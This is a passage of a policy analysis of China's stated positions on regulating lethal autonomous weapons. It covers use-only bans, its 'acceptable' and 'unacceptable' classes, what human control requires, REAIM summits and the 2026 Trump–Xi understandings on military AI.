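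A protocol on autonomous weapons could likewise leave image recognition alone and prohibit states from building it into certain weapons. This would be fairly easy under China's definition, because no civilian company needs a machine that carries a lethal payload, cannot be shut off and kills indiscriminately. The dual-use objection is much stronger against a broad ban, which might cover any weapon that selects its own targets, because the engineers who build such weapons might be hard to distinguish from those who build civilian drones. China used the objection in 2022 to argue for keeping the class of regulated weapons small, and did not apply it to the few weapons it called unacceptable.

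### Whether anyone can verify a ban on development

Of these treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention has the most demanding inspections. Inspectors visit factories, check records and can take samples. By the end of 2024 China had received 701 on-site inspections, 508 of them at civilian industrial facilities, according to China Daily. China evidently does not object in principle to foreign inspectors visiting its civilian industrial sites.

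Inspecting software would be harder. Suppose two drones have the same airframe, camera and warhead, but only one waits for a soldier's approval. An inspector could not tell them apart from the outside. She would need to see the code, and perhaps the training data, and the army could install a different version after she left. Armies would also be reluctant to show her the code because it could reveal how to deceive the weapon.

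But states have banned development without being able to verify it. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining, which shows how badly an unverified ban can fail. Yet governments, including China's, have generally tried to strengthen the convention rather than replace it with a ban on use. In a statement for its fiftieth anniversary, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs encouraged the members to agree on concrete measures, "including possible legally binding ones".

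The premise also depends on use being easier to verify than development. This is often true of poison gas, because it leaves traces in soil and victims' bodies. An autonomous attack may leave the same wreckage as a remote-controlled one. The attacker can say that a soldier approved the strike, and an outsider would need the weapon's logs to check. Investigators would also have to show that nobody could have stopped the weapon and that it had learned beyond human expectations to prove a violation of the ban China proposes. A ban on use would probably be no easier to police than a ban on development, and the investigation could begin only after people had died.

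### The blinding laser model

In 2016 and 2022, China chose the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers as its model. The protocol prohibits using these lasers or transferring them to anyone else, but not developing, producing or possessing them. It does not provide for inspections.

| Treaty or proposal | Development and production | Possession | Transfer | Use | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
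| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Prohibited | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Not named in the main ban, but members treat it as prohibited | None |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Yes |
| Protocol on blinding lasers, 1995 | Not covered | Not covered | Prohibited | Prohibited | None |
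| China's call of April 2018 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered, if "use only" is literal | Prohibited | None mentioned |

Taken literally, China's 2018 call was narrower than the laser protocol China wanted to imitate, which also bans transfer. A state that can neither use nor sell a weapon has less reason to make it. Without a rule on transfer, a company could still build the weapon for export, possibly to a government outside the treaty. China may not have thought about transfer when it answered the campaigners. To follow the protocol faithfully, it would have to accept a ban on exports too.

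### "When conditions are ripe"

In April 2018 China expressed a wish to negotiate, and neither the campaign nor Kania reports any condition. In October 2024 China did state a condition, saying in its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement of the Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2024) that it considered it necessary to negotiate and reach a binding instrument "when conditions are ripe". It also hoped for "consensus by all parties on issues such as definition, characterization and scope".

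A year later, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) supported negotiations "when the conditions are mature". The change from "ripe" in 2024 to "mature" probably means nothing, since the Chinese word *chengshu* can be translated either way. The statement is clearer than China's 2024 position that agreement on working characterisations and scope comes before any negotiations. It no longer mentions a definition, which may be a small concession, because states can agree on a working characterisation more easily than on a legal definition.

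The two statements suggest that "ripe" means states have first agreed on at least a working definition of an autonomous weapon, and then on which of these weapons a treaty would prohibit or regulate. Gerald Mako interprets the formula the same way in his analysis for the Lieber Institute.

The working description that the GGE adopted in September 2026 arguably meets the requirement for a characterisation. According to a UN transcript, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told the preparatory meeting later that month that the Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC saw the coming Review Conference as "the clearest path available" to a decision to start negotiations. They evidently thought conditions were ripe enough. But a description of autonomous weapons does not settle which ones to prohibit, and the conference in November agreed only on more talks.

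China can defend its order of steps as ordinary caution. A government does not want to commit itself to a treaty whose scope it doesn't know, and negotiations may fail if the parties have different weapons in mind. The objection is that states usually settle such matters during negotiations. Wareham argued in 2018 that differences over the meaning of human control were "best addressed during negotiations of a new instrument". If states must resolve them beforehand, they end up negotiating in preliminary talks, where nobody has promised to conclude a treaty.

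Requiring consensus by *all* parties makes the condition much harder to meet. Russia or the United States, which have opposed a new treaty, can block that consensus indefinitely, and so can China. Mako argues that China's narrow criteria for prohibition help keep states divided over scope. China's own proposal thus makes it harder to reach the agreement on which its support for a treaty depends. China has set no deadline and named no smaller number of states whose agreement would be enough.

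### Whether the ban is still limited to use

Human Rights Watch found that by 2020 China had not explicitly renewed its 2018 call for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. In December 2021, China published *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), which covers military AI in general. The Next Web (2021) objected that the paper did not mention restricting machines that can choose and fire on targets autonomously.

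In its 2022 proposal, the most important later text, China asks for a legal instrument "to prohibit such weapons systems", meaning those with all five characteristics, and does not limit the prohibition to use. Read alone, these words could cover development and possession, but the same sentence refers to the blinding laser protocol, which covers neither. Elsewhere in the proposal, China asks countries to "enhance self-restraint on research and development activities", which leaves each government to decide how much to restrain itself.

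China has discussed development in similar terms since then. In October 2024 it wanted states to be "prudent and responsible" in developing and using military AI, and in October 2025 it asked for restraint in developing AI weapons. Both times it supported a binding instrument without specifying what the instrument would prohibit. China's *Working paper* (2025), submitted to the CCW that November, mentioned neither a ban on autonomous weapons nor a binding instrument, only continued discussions and "substantive progress as soon as possible". This omission is weak evidence that China's position changed, because the paper was about the whole convention and dealt at length with mine clearance. The Chinese delegate's call in September 2026 for "continuous development of rules" did not make clear whether the position had changed.

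China did not repeat the words "use only" or ask for a ban on development in any of these statements. It probably still wants to ban only use, since it has had several occasions to extend its proposed ban to development and has asked only for restraint. However, the evidence is a 2018 statement and the wording of later papers, so it would be too strong to say that China has restated the "use only" position up to November 2026.

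### Hedging or consistent practice

Many outside observers think China is hedging. A ban on use restricts China little in peacetime and lets it support the treaty's humanitarian aims while its engineers continue developing the weapons. If a rival deploys them, China can respond quickly. Human Rights Watch called the exemption for development and production "unsurprising", since China is among the countries most advanced in pursuing such weapons. *China and the Ethics of Military AI* (Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson, 2026), a study of Chinese official, military and academic writing, describes China as using ambiguity strategically to balance international cooperation with national security. Kania sees a parallel in cyber policy, where China denounced American "cyber hegemonism" while building its own offensive capabilities.

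China's position may also have a less suspicious explanation. Kania herself cites research by the political scientist Iain Johnston, who found that China after Mao was sometimes willing to accept arms control treaties that constrained it. Limits on use are familiar in Chinese policy. Since 1964 China has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, while keeping and improving its arsenal. It belongs to the CCW but has stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, and in 2017 it abstained on a UN resolution urging states to join the Convention on Cluster Munitions, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. The mine and cluster munition treaties prohibit production and stockpiling as well as use. On this reading, China in 2018 was asking for the kind of rule it usually accepts for conventional weapons.

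China accepted bans on development in the biological and chemical weapons conventions, which complicates this account. China seems to give up a weapon entirely when it doesn't intend to keep it, and otherwise to prefer limits on use. Other military powers often do the same. Doing this consistently is itself a form of hedging, so the two explanations conflict less than they first appear to.

Consistent practice explains fairly well why China would ban only use, since it was already proposing a protocol on use in 2016, before it had a narrow definition to protect. It explains less well why China went from wanting to "negotiate and conclude" a protocol to supporting negotiations at some later time. Governments negotiated the laser protocol, which China still recommends as a model, without requiring an agreed definition first, and defined blinding lasers in its text.

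## China's acceptable and unacceptable systems

In a working paper it gave the GGE in July 2022, China proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have all five characteristics that China lists, while acceptable ones stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time. Many weapons fit neither description, and hardly any would meet the conditions for a ban, so China's proposals for acceptable weapons matter more in practice.

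### Autonomy outside the killing chain

In the paper, China argues that autonomy raises humanitarian concerns only when it enters the "killing chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike. It gives the example of a drone that collects intelligence, which is outside the chain. However autonomous such a drone is, China says, its autonomy "will not lead to humanitarian concerns". The paper also says that autonomy makes armed forces less dependent on people and outside resources and helps them survive on the battlefield.

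The example conflicts with China's own list of links in the chain. The list starts with observation, and a reconnaissance drone observes, so by that list it belongs to the chain. The list matches the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act) of the American air force colonel John Boyd.

A drone's autonomy is harmless enough when it photographs a valley and an analyst studies the pictures the next day. But its software might instead label a vehicle as a missile launcher and send the coordinates to an artillery battery, which fires two minutes later. The drone is unarmed and a soldier fires the gun, but he relies on the label. If the vehicle is really a milk tanker, its driver dies because of the drone's error. China's claim holds for the photographs but not for the label. The paper concerns only platforms with a lethal payload, so this drone would be in neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable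 class.

China correctly argues that autonomy at some links need not make a weapon indiscriminate. A missile can steer itself around a hill, for example, without selecting its target. But China does not say which links require a person to act, and letting software decide what to attack is a much bigger step than letting it steer.

### Offensive and defensive, anti-equipment and anti-personnel

China also asks the GGE to distinguish remote-controlled, automatic and autonomous weapons from one another, offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons that target equipment from those that target people. It expects these distinctions to make the discussions "more scientific and accurate" and to help developing countries understand the technology.

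The most useful distinction is probably between weapons that target equipment and weapons that target people. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles poses much less danger to civilians than a drone that hunts people. *Trends in Discussion on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS) Regulations* (Iwamoto 2023), a detailed Japanese account of the 2022 talks, reports that the United States made a similar point that June. The distinction depends on what the weapon searches for rather than on who is killed, since an attack on a tank usually kills the crew too.

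Offence is harder to separate from defence. An air defence system protects its own side's troops just as well when they are invading another country. Defenders are also bound by the same laws of war as attackers, and Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". The distinction works better if "defensive" means only that a weapon stops incoming missiles and shells.

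China's descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable weapons do not mention these distinctions between offence and defence or between equipment and personnel. A drone that attacks soldiers and a gun that shoots down missiles could both be acceptable under the same conditions.

### What human control requires

An acceptable weapon may have "a high degree of autonomy", China writes, but must be "always under human control". It explains this phrase by three conditions:

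- People can use the weapon in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner".
- People can suspend it "at any time".
- It complies with the basic principles of international humanitarian law, such as distinction, proportionality and precaution.

China does not require anyone to approve a target or watch the weapon. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, places China's approach closer to having a human on the loop than to having one approve every attack. He also describes China's standard as "meaningful human control", but China's 2022 paper refers only to "human control", so its three conditions are a safer guide to China's position.

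The four adjectives in the first condition are hard to test. China gives no failure rate above which a weapon stops being reliable and does not explain how "credible" differs from "reliable". The legal condition is clearer, but it depends on where and how an army uses the weapon. A munition that searches for tanks may be lawful in an empty desert but unlawful in a crowded town. The legal condition is therefore more useful to commanders than to a government deciding what to buy.

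The remaining condition, the power to suspend, is the most concrete and, on its face, a strict one. Under China's wording, somebody must always be able to intervene during the attack. Canada took a looser view, according to Acheson (2022), *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, a report for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom. It held that keeping human control throughout a weapon's life cycle did not necessarily mean controlling every system in real time.

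Read literally, "at any time" includes the last second of a dive, when no command could make a difference. A sensible reading would allow for a short final phase in which nobody can stop the weapon, but China does not specify whether that phase could last two seconds or two minutes. It also uses "suspended" here but "terminate" in its description of unacceptable weapons. A pause might be enough for a drone that can circle and wait, but not for a missile that cannot stay in the air.

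### Who regulates the acceptable weapons

China suggests a legal instrument for unacceptable systems. For acceptable systems, it supports "tiered and categorized regulation", measures to reduce risk, training for the people who develop and use them, and "necessary human-machine interaction" throughout the weapons' life cycle. States would share experience through case studies and workshops, but would "decide on their own specific measures and implementation mechanism" according to their national situations.

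China defended this discretion when the GGE discussed its draft report on 27 July 2022. Iwamoto writes that China supported defining controllable ways to use the weapons but wanted any rules to allow for each country's circumstances, such as its level of technological development. This is partly reasonable, since a small army cannot run the same tests as a large one. But an army that cannot test its weapons thoroughly has more reason to restrict them, and China's approach would let it restrict them less.

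Observers disagree about how much new law China was proposing. In *Proposals Related to Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a comparison for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Anand and Puscas (2023) count China's paper among those calling for new law. Boulanin, who surveyed the 2022 talks for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, does not list it among the proposals that expressly demanded a binding instrument. Each description is partly right, because China suggests that states "could consider" working towards a binding ban on the unacceptable weapons but proposes no binding rules for the acceptable ones, which include nearly all the autonomous weapons that armies would want.

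### A stop button and an empty chair

The two classes leave a gap because each has several conditions. A weapon that lacks even one of the five characteristics falls outside the unacceptable class, but it is acceptable only if it also meets the three conditions of human control.

Imagine that a unit launches twelve loitering munitions at night. Each has a working abort link, but nobody is assigned to watch the screen.

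| Time | Who or what decides | Information available |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | A commander chooses the area, armoured vehicles as the target type and a two-hour limit | Photographs from the afternoon and a report that the villagers have left |
| 21:30 | The crew launches the munitions | A signal that the abort link works |
| 22:10 | Software on one munition selects a vehicle and begins the dive | A thermal image that resembles an armoured vehicle |
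| 22:10 | Nobody decides whether to abort, because the crew is preparing the next launch | An alert on the unattended screen |

The munition clearly falls outside China's "unacceptable" category, because it has an abort link, looks for one type of target and does not learn. Whether it is acceptable depends on what China means by control. If it is enough that somebody could stop the weapon, the operator's absence does not matter. If somebody must actually exercise control, the munition was not under control after launch. It then has one of the characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, the absence of human intervention and control while it carries out its task.

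The legal condition might settle the matter. Attackers must call off a strike if it becomes clear that the target is civilian, and a crew that isn't watching the video can't notice this. One can argue that a unit fails to take feasible precautions if it has a working video link and enough soldiers to watch it but leaves it unwatched. The commander could reply that the village was empty and the time limit short, so he had already done what the law required. China's paper would leave this dispute to the commander's own government.

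### A robot that learns a little

Learning causes a different problem. Suppose an armed robot guards an ammunition depot. When its software classifies someone as an attacker, the robot shouts a warning, alerts an operator and fires after eight seconds unless the operator stops it or the person retreats. The software also learns from the operator, becoming slower to classify similar movements as an attack if he cancels an alert and quicker if he lets it stand.

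Before delivery, the engineers use data from a test range to decide how far the software may adjust itself. Government reviewers then approve the version they have tested. Over the next six weeks, the night operator ignores dozens of alerts about people carrying pipes and planks, because the people walk away when they hear the warning. He doesn't realise that he is training the robot. In the seventh week it classifies a deaf worker with a ladder as an attacker. The operator has eight seconds and a grainy picture, and he trusts the alert because he thinks the robot still works as it did when it arrived.

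This robot does not fall into China's unacceptable category either, because the operator can stop it and its learning stays within limits set by the engineers. It also meets the requirement that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon. China sets no limit on learning by acceptable weapons, so only the reliability requirement might exclude the robot. The robot has changed somewhat since the reviewers approved it, but China does not require them to test it again. The GGE's rolling text is better on this point, since it calls for a new legal review after modifications that significantly affect target selection.

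The stop command works in both cases, but the crew with the munitions lacks information because nobody is watching, and the operator at the depot has an outdated idea of what the robot will do. China's conditions directly address whether a person can stop the system, but not whether that person will see a reason to.

### When the enemy jams the link

Now suppose that the crew does watch the munitions, sees one diving towards a bus and sends the abort command, but the enemy is jamming the radio link. The result depends on what the makers programmed the munition to do when it loses contact:

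- It breaks off and flies home or crashes in an empty field.
- It circles without attacking until contact returns.
- It goes on attacking until a timer destroys it.
- It carries on as if nothing had happened.

If the munition breaks off or circles, no human suspends it at that moment, but people arranged the suspension beforehand and the passengers on the bus survive. This could reasonably be counted as human control. A munition that goes on attacking, with or without a timer, fails the condition that people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. It is still not unacceptable, because it looks for a particular kind of target and does not learn.

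A French and German outline of 2021 included communication links and the ability to deactivate a weapon when necessary, "unless technically not feasible", as Anand and Puscas report. China includes no such exception, but it wants countries to take "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" into account when they regulate acceptable weapons. This might mean that countries should prepare for jamming, or that they should tolerate a lost link because jamming is so common.

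The strict reading fits the words "at any time" better. Under that reading, a weapon with a stop button would satisfy the paper only if it also stopped attacking when the button no longer worked. Armies have reason to dislike this rule, because an enemy could defeat a whole attack by jamming the signal. The rule would also be awkward for underwater weapons, which are often out of radio contact even without jamming because radio waves travel poorly through seawater.

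### How other delegations answered in 2022

China had already proposed a new CCW protocol to ban unacceptable autonomous weapons before it circulated the paper. According to Iwamoto, it made the proposal at an informal online meeting in late June and drew on concepts from its earlier position papers.

When the GGE discussed the paper on 25 July, Canada questioned the emphasis on lethality because it might allow states to make and use non-lethal autonomous weapons. According to Acheson, China replied that the five characteristics had to be taken together. This did not really answer Canada's concern, because if states prohibit only weapons with all five characteristics, a weapon designed to blind or injure people without killing them is exempt, whatever its other characteristics.

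Other replies the next day concerned the two-class approach in general. Iwamoto reports that the United States complained of too many competing terms, including "acceptable" and "unacceptable" weapons, and preferred wording the GGE had already adopted by consensus. Japan wanted states to judge weapons by whether they were compatible with humanitarian law, not by their degree of autonomy. Japan's position is a fair criticism of China's ban, which depends partly on autonomy and learning, but less so of its acceptable class, which requires compliance with the law.

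Russia asked why such a scheme should apply only to autonomous weapons. It also said it could not imagine a state deliberately developing a weapon to harm civilians. China's version is especially open to the second objection, because its ban covers only weapons that kill regardless of target.

Most delegations liked the idea of prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest, but they disagreed about where to draw the line. Seven European states, for example, wanted to outlaw weapons operating completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, whether or not they were also indiscriminate or able to learn. The GGE removed all the substantive conclusions from its draft report, so the 2022 talks reached no agreement on China's distinction between acceptable and unacceptable systems.

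### The split from 2024 to 2026

The general structure has since become familiar in Geneva. In the *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025), a group of states praised the rolling text for following the "widely supported 'two-tier' approach". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), a statement to the GGE on 1 September, likewise welcomes the draft's combination of prohibitions and regulations. These states and campaigners do not necessarily accept China's criteria. Mako gives systems without context-appropriate human control as an example of what the states behind the joint statement wanted to prohibit, which is a much larger class than the one China would prohibit.

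Mako writes that Chinese delegates at the 2025 sessions repeatedly stressed the need for weapons to stay "always under human control". But China's working paper of November 2025 did not mention the distinction between acceptable and unacceptable systems. In it, China cited its papers on military AI and AI ethics as examples of its contributions, but not the 2022 paper, although the list was not meant to be complete.

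On 2 March 2026, China questioned a sentence in the draft then before the GGE, which stated that a weapon could still count as autonomous if a human operator "sets the parameters of the targets". The Chinese delegate found this vague, according to the machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). She asked whether an operator who sets the parameters for identifying, selecting and engaging targets is intervening. If so, she argued, the weapon should not count as a lethal autonomous weapon. China wanted the GGE to discuss the sentence further or delete it.

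If setting parameters before launch counts as intervention, the twelve munitions in the example above are not autonomous weapons, because their commander set them to search for armoured vehicles. Nobody would then have to decide whether they are acceptable with no operator present, because the rules for acceptable weapons would not apply to them, although general humanitarian law still would. Almost every weapon has parameters of some kind, so the acceptable class could become nearly empty.

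China may have meant something narrower. The delegate's example concerned the phase of selecting and engaging targets, so she may have been thinking of an operator who gives instructions during the attack. She also phrased the point as a question. But other delegations had already seen the danger of a loophole. Pakistan warned that a state could claim its weapon does not identify targets autonomously because it only acts on preloaded data. Canada, speaking before China, said that setting target parameters was not enough human involvement to exclude a weapon.

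At the same meeting, China opposed including long-established conventional weapons that are already subject to humanitarian law. The United States disagreed and counted loitering munitions, air defence systems and ships' close-in guns among lethal autonomous weapons. Under the 2022 paper, a ship's gun that its crew can switch off would probably be an acceptable autonomous weapon, and states would have to regulate it as one. Under the view China expressed in March 2026, the gun might be outside the talks.

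China has not publicly withdrawn the two classes or moved the line between them. But the classes would apply to fewer weapons if the GGE accepted the comments China made in March. At the preparatory meeting in September 2026, Austria called for a protocol "to draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable", according to the United Nations transcript. China spoke next but did not mention its own proposal for where to draw it.

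## Human control in China's wider military AI principles

China's proposals to the GGE deal with autonomous weapons. In other documents, China calls for human control of all military AI, or of AI in general, so those documents also apply to software that analyses intelligence or plans operations.

### Five documents and a speech

China submitted a position paper on military AI to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in December 2021. Its ambassador, Li Song, described the paper as China's first proposal on regulating military AI and the first of its kind under the CCW, according to the state news agency Xinhua (2021). In November 2022 he presented a paper on AI ethics to the CCW's annual meeting, according to Global Times' *China calls for strengthening AI ethical governance* (2022). China's *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) sets out principles for AI in general.

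In April 2025, China restated its military principles in a submission to the United Nations, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025). It restated them again that November in a white paper on arms control. The Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* compares the white paper with those of 1995 and 2005 and identifies its chapter on outer space, cyberspace and AI as new. According to China Daily's *China urges stronger arms control cooperation* (2026), Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, listed four principles for military AI, starting with human control, when he addressed the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026.

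| Document | Subject | Who should act | Words on human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position paper, December 2021 | Military AI | "Countries" | Weapons "must be under human control", with "efforts" to let people suspend them whenever necessary |
| Position paper, November 2022 | Ethics of AI in general | Governments, by placing requirements on developers | "ensure that AI is always under the control of humans" |
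| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | AI in general | Developers | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| Submission to the United Nations, April 2025 | Military AI | Countries in general | "relevant weapon systems must be under human control" |
| White paper, November 2025 | Arms control, including military AI | Countries in general | Weapons "are under human control to prevent unauthorized actions" |
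| Speech at the United Nations, October 2026 | Arms control, including military AI | Countries in general | "relevant weapons systems must remain under human control" |

Of the six texts, only the 2021 paper mentions suspending a weapon, and there China asks only for "efforts". China took a firmer position in its July 2022 working paper on LAWS, under which a weapon is acceptable only if it can be suspended. The omission of suspension from later texts doesn't prove that China has changed its mind, since the 2025 and 2026 texts are short summaries, and both the submission and the white paper cite the 2021 paper approvingly.

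The 2023 initiative is weaker on military matters than its wording on human control suggests. Its only sentence about armed forces asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. The phrase about human control is in a separate paragraph on testing and trustworthy technology.

### Responsibility, control of weapons and control of technology

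These documents conflate three distinct ideas. Human responsibility means that a person answers for what a weapon does. In 2021 China expressed this idea, in an awkward translation, by asking countries to regard "human as the final subject of responsibility". Human control of weapons means that people influence what a weapon attacks. State control of technology means that governments decide who may develop or obtain AI and how it may be developed. China means this third idea when it asks countries to limit the spread of military AI and restrict the military use of data (2021), to stop developers from using risky technology prematurely (2022), or to keep AI away from terrorists (2023).

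Suppose a navy sends an armed robot boat to patrol a strait for six hours without radio contact. The government controls the technology tightly by licensing the manufacturer, keeping the code secret and forbidding exports. Under the navy's rules, the officer who launched the boat is responsible for whatever it sinks. But once the boat has left, nobody can influence which ships it attacks, beyond the limits the officer set before launch. Conversely, a militia fighter who steers a hobby drone with a grenade attached has complete control of his weapon, although no government controls the technology and no court may ever hold him responsible.

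China usually mentions human responsibility for weapons and human control of them together. Sun, for example, told the committee in a single sentence that humans must remain "the ultimate responsible actors" and that weapons must remain under human control. Combining them is sensible because a weapon ought to meet both requirements, but a statement about one subject is not evidence about another. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors in October 2026 that China and the United States should ensure that AI's development "remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). He was talking about AI as a whole, so one can't infer from his remark what China thinks a drone crew should do.

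The white paper gives a purpose for control, "to prevent unauthorized actions". These could be actions by a machine that nobody ordered, or a unit's use of a machine without its superiors' permission. Under either reading, a weapon that chooses its own targets within its orders does nothing unauthorized. If the navy authorized the robot boat to sink any warship in the strait, every such attack would be authorized, and control would mean little more than making sure the boat followed orders. However, China may have meant the phrase only as an example of what control achieves.

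In the same passage, China writes that "human beings rather than weapons" should decide the outcome of a war. The idea goes back at least to Mao Zedong, who wrote in 1938 that people, not things, are decisive in war. The idea is about what wins wars, so an army could believe it and still let drones select targets.

### Whether China commits itself

China is one of the "countries" it is advising here, so it can hardly claim to be exempt. But it uses different language when it wants to bind itself. In the white paper's passage on the arms trade, as published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China "undertakes not to sell weapons to entities with no governmental authorization". It says only that "it is essential to ensure" that weapons are under human control.

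The section on military AI does contain one promise in the first type of language, that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race". In the same sentence, China says it is modernising its forces in accordance with "global military revolution trends", among other things. This implies that China will adopt AI quickly if other armies do, which outsiders would find hard to distinguish from an arms race.

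China also says it is taking steps at home, such as strengthening education in AI-related military ethics. In the November 2022 paper, it says its recommendations on ethics draw on "its own policies and practices", but it does not identify them. None of the six texts specifies what a PLA commander must do before launching an autonomous weapon.

### "Meaningful human control"

The phrase "meaningful human control" does not occur in the 2021 position paper, the recommendations of November 2022, the Global AI Governance Initiative, the 2025 submission, the white paper's section on military AI or the parts of Sun's speech that China Daily quotes. Commentators nevertheless sometimes credit China with supporting meaningful human control, as Gerald Mako does in his analysis for the Lieber Institute.

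Campaigners added the word "meaningful" to "human control" to exclude control in name only. For example, a soldier who approves forty strikes a minute without looking at the pictures has some control, but it is hardly meaningful. China leaves the word out, which lets it avoid specifying how much time and information a person needs to exercise control.

China comes closest to the idea in its November 2022 paper, where it wants the people involved with an AI product to "fully understand the functions, features, limitations and potential risks" (China, 2022). This would help the guard at the ammunition depot in the previous section, who did not know that his robot had been learning from him. However, the requirement concerns "AI products and services", and the paper's recommendations do not mention weapons, although China presented the paper at a meeting about weapons.

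China has not adopted the standard of meaningful human control in these documents, but none of this shows that it rejects the standard, as Russia does. Attributing the standard to China makes its position sound more definite than it is.

### China and the REAIM summits

Since 2023 a group of governments has held summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, which end with non-binding declarations. China's record is mixed, according to Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, a commentary for the Canadian think tank CIGI:

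- **The Hague, 2023:** China endorsed the joint declaration.
- **Seoul, 2024:** More than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a "Blueprint for Action". China did not.
- **Spain, 2026:** Only 35 of 85 participating countries signed "Pathways to Action". China, Israel, Russia and the United States all refused.

China's general preference for the United Nations may explain the refusals. In the white paper, China complains of "discriminatory and exclusive rules" made by "certain country blocs" and says it wants the UN to play the central role. But China endorsed the declaration from the summit in The Hague, which was not a UN meeting either.

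Perhaps China was willing to sign a general text but not a more detailed one. The agreement in Spain was meant to put the ideas of the first two summits into practice, and it drew on an expert report that called for human responsibility to be built into every stage of a system's life. But China had called for human-machine interaction "across the entire life cycle of weapons" in its 2021 paper, so the principle cannot have been the obstacle. China also accepted a commitment on military AI in 2024, when Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden, two months after the Seoul summit, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

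Three summits are too few to establish either explanation. China's refusals suggest that it is reluctant to let a group of mostly Western-aligned governments work out the details of human responsibility and control, but they are poor evidence that it opposes either. The American refusal in 2026 made China's less conspicuous, but it doesn't explain why China refused in 2024, when the United States signed.

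### The Trump–Xi understandings of 2026

Presidents Xi and Trump met three times in 2026. In Beijing in May, they agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). During Xi's visit to Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

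The September agreement on AI between the United States and China covers "risks and benefits" and does not mention human control or weapons. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two governments' versions, which are almost identical, so officials had evidently negotiated the text. The White House called the technology "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, while China's State Council called it AI. The next exchange was to take place "by" November in the American version and "in" November in the Chinese one.

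For the meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, the two accounts are much further apart. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement on military AI in a television interview the next day. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of it:

- Humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes.
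- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), contains no such agreement. Xi says that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control", but he does not mention military decisions. The readout attributes this proposal to Xi alone, whereas it reports that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship. Trump's remarks in the readout do not mention AI.

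The readout doesn't contradict Bessent's account. If all AI stays under human control, military AI does too, and governments routinely leave things out of their summaries. Xi may well have agreed to something like what Bessent described, but an American official's spoken recollection is weak evidence of the exact terms China accepted. The evidence for the Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons is stronger because both governments published it.

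On 10 November, before the meeting, Bessent expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He mentioned this alongside pre-release testing of advanced models, and it is close to what Xi said in Shenzhen. The military version may have emerged in the meeting, or Bessent may have given a general remark a more specific meaning afterwards.

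Treasury Secretary Bessent announced the understanding on military AI, probably because the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade talks, which he leads for the United States. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the dialogue's place in those talks. Trade officials can agree on a principle, but the armed forces would have to turn it into orders. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side had explained by 28 November how the understanding would work. A treaty seems unlikely soon, since Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the meeting, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported.

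### What counts as a major military action

Bessent's three versions would have very different effects. For example, an admiral might order an attack on an enemy fleet at dawn, after which 300 loitering munitions find and strike targets all day without anyone approving the individual strikes. The version about launching an operation would permit this, because the admiral launched it. The version about "any military decisions" would require a person to be involved in every strike, although "involved" could mean only that someone had set the munitions' limits that morning. Under the version about a "major military action", the answer depends on whether that means a single strike or the whole day's fighting.

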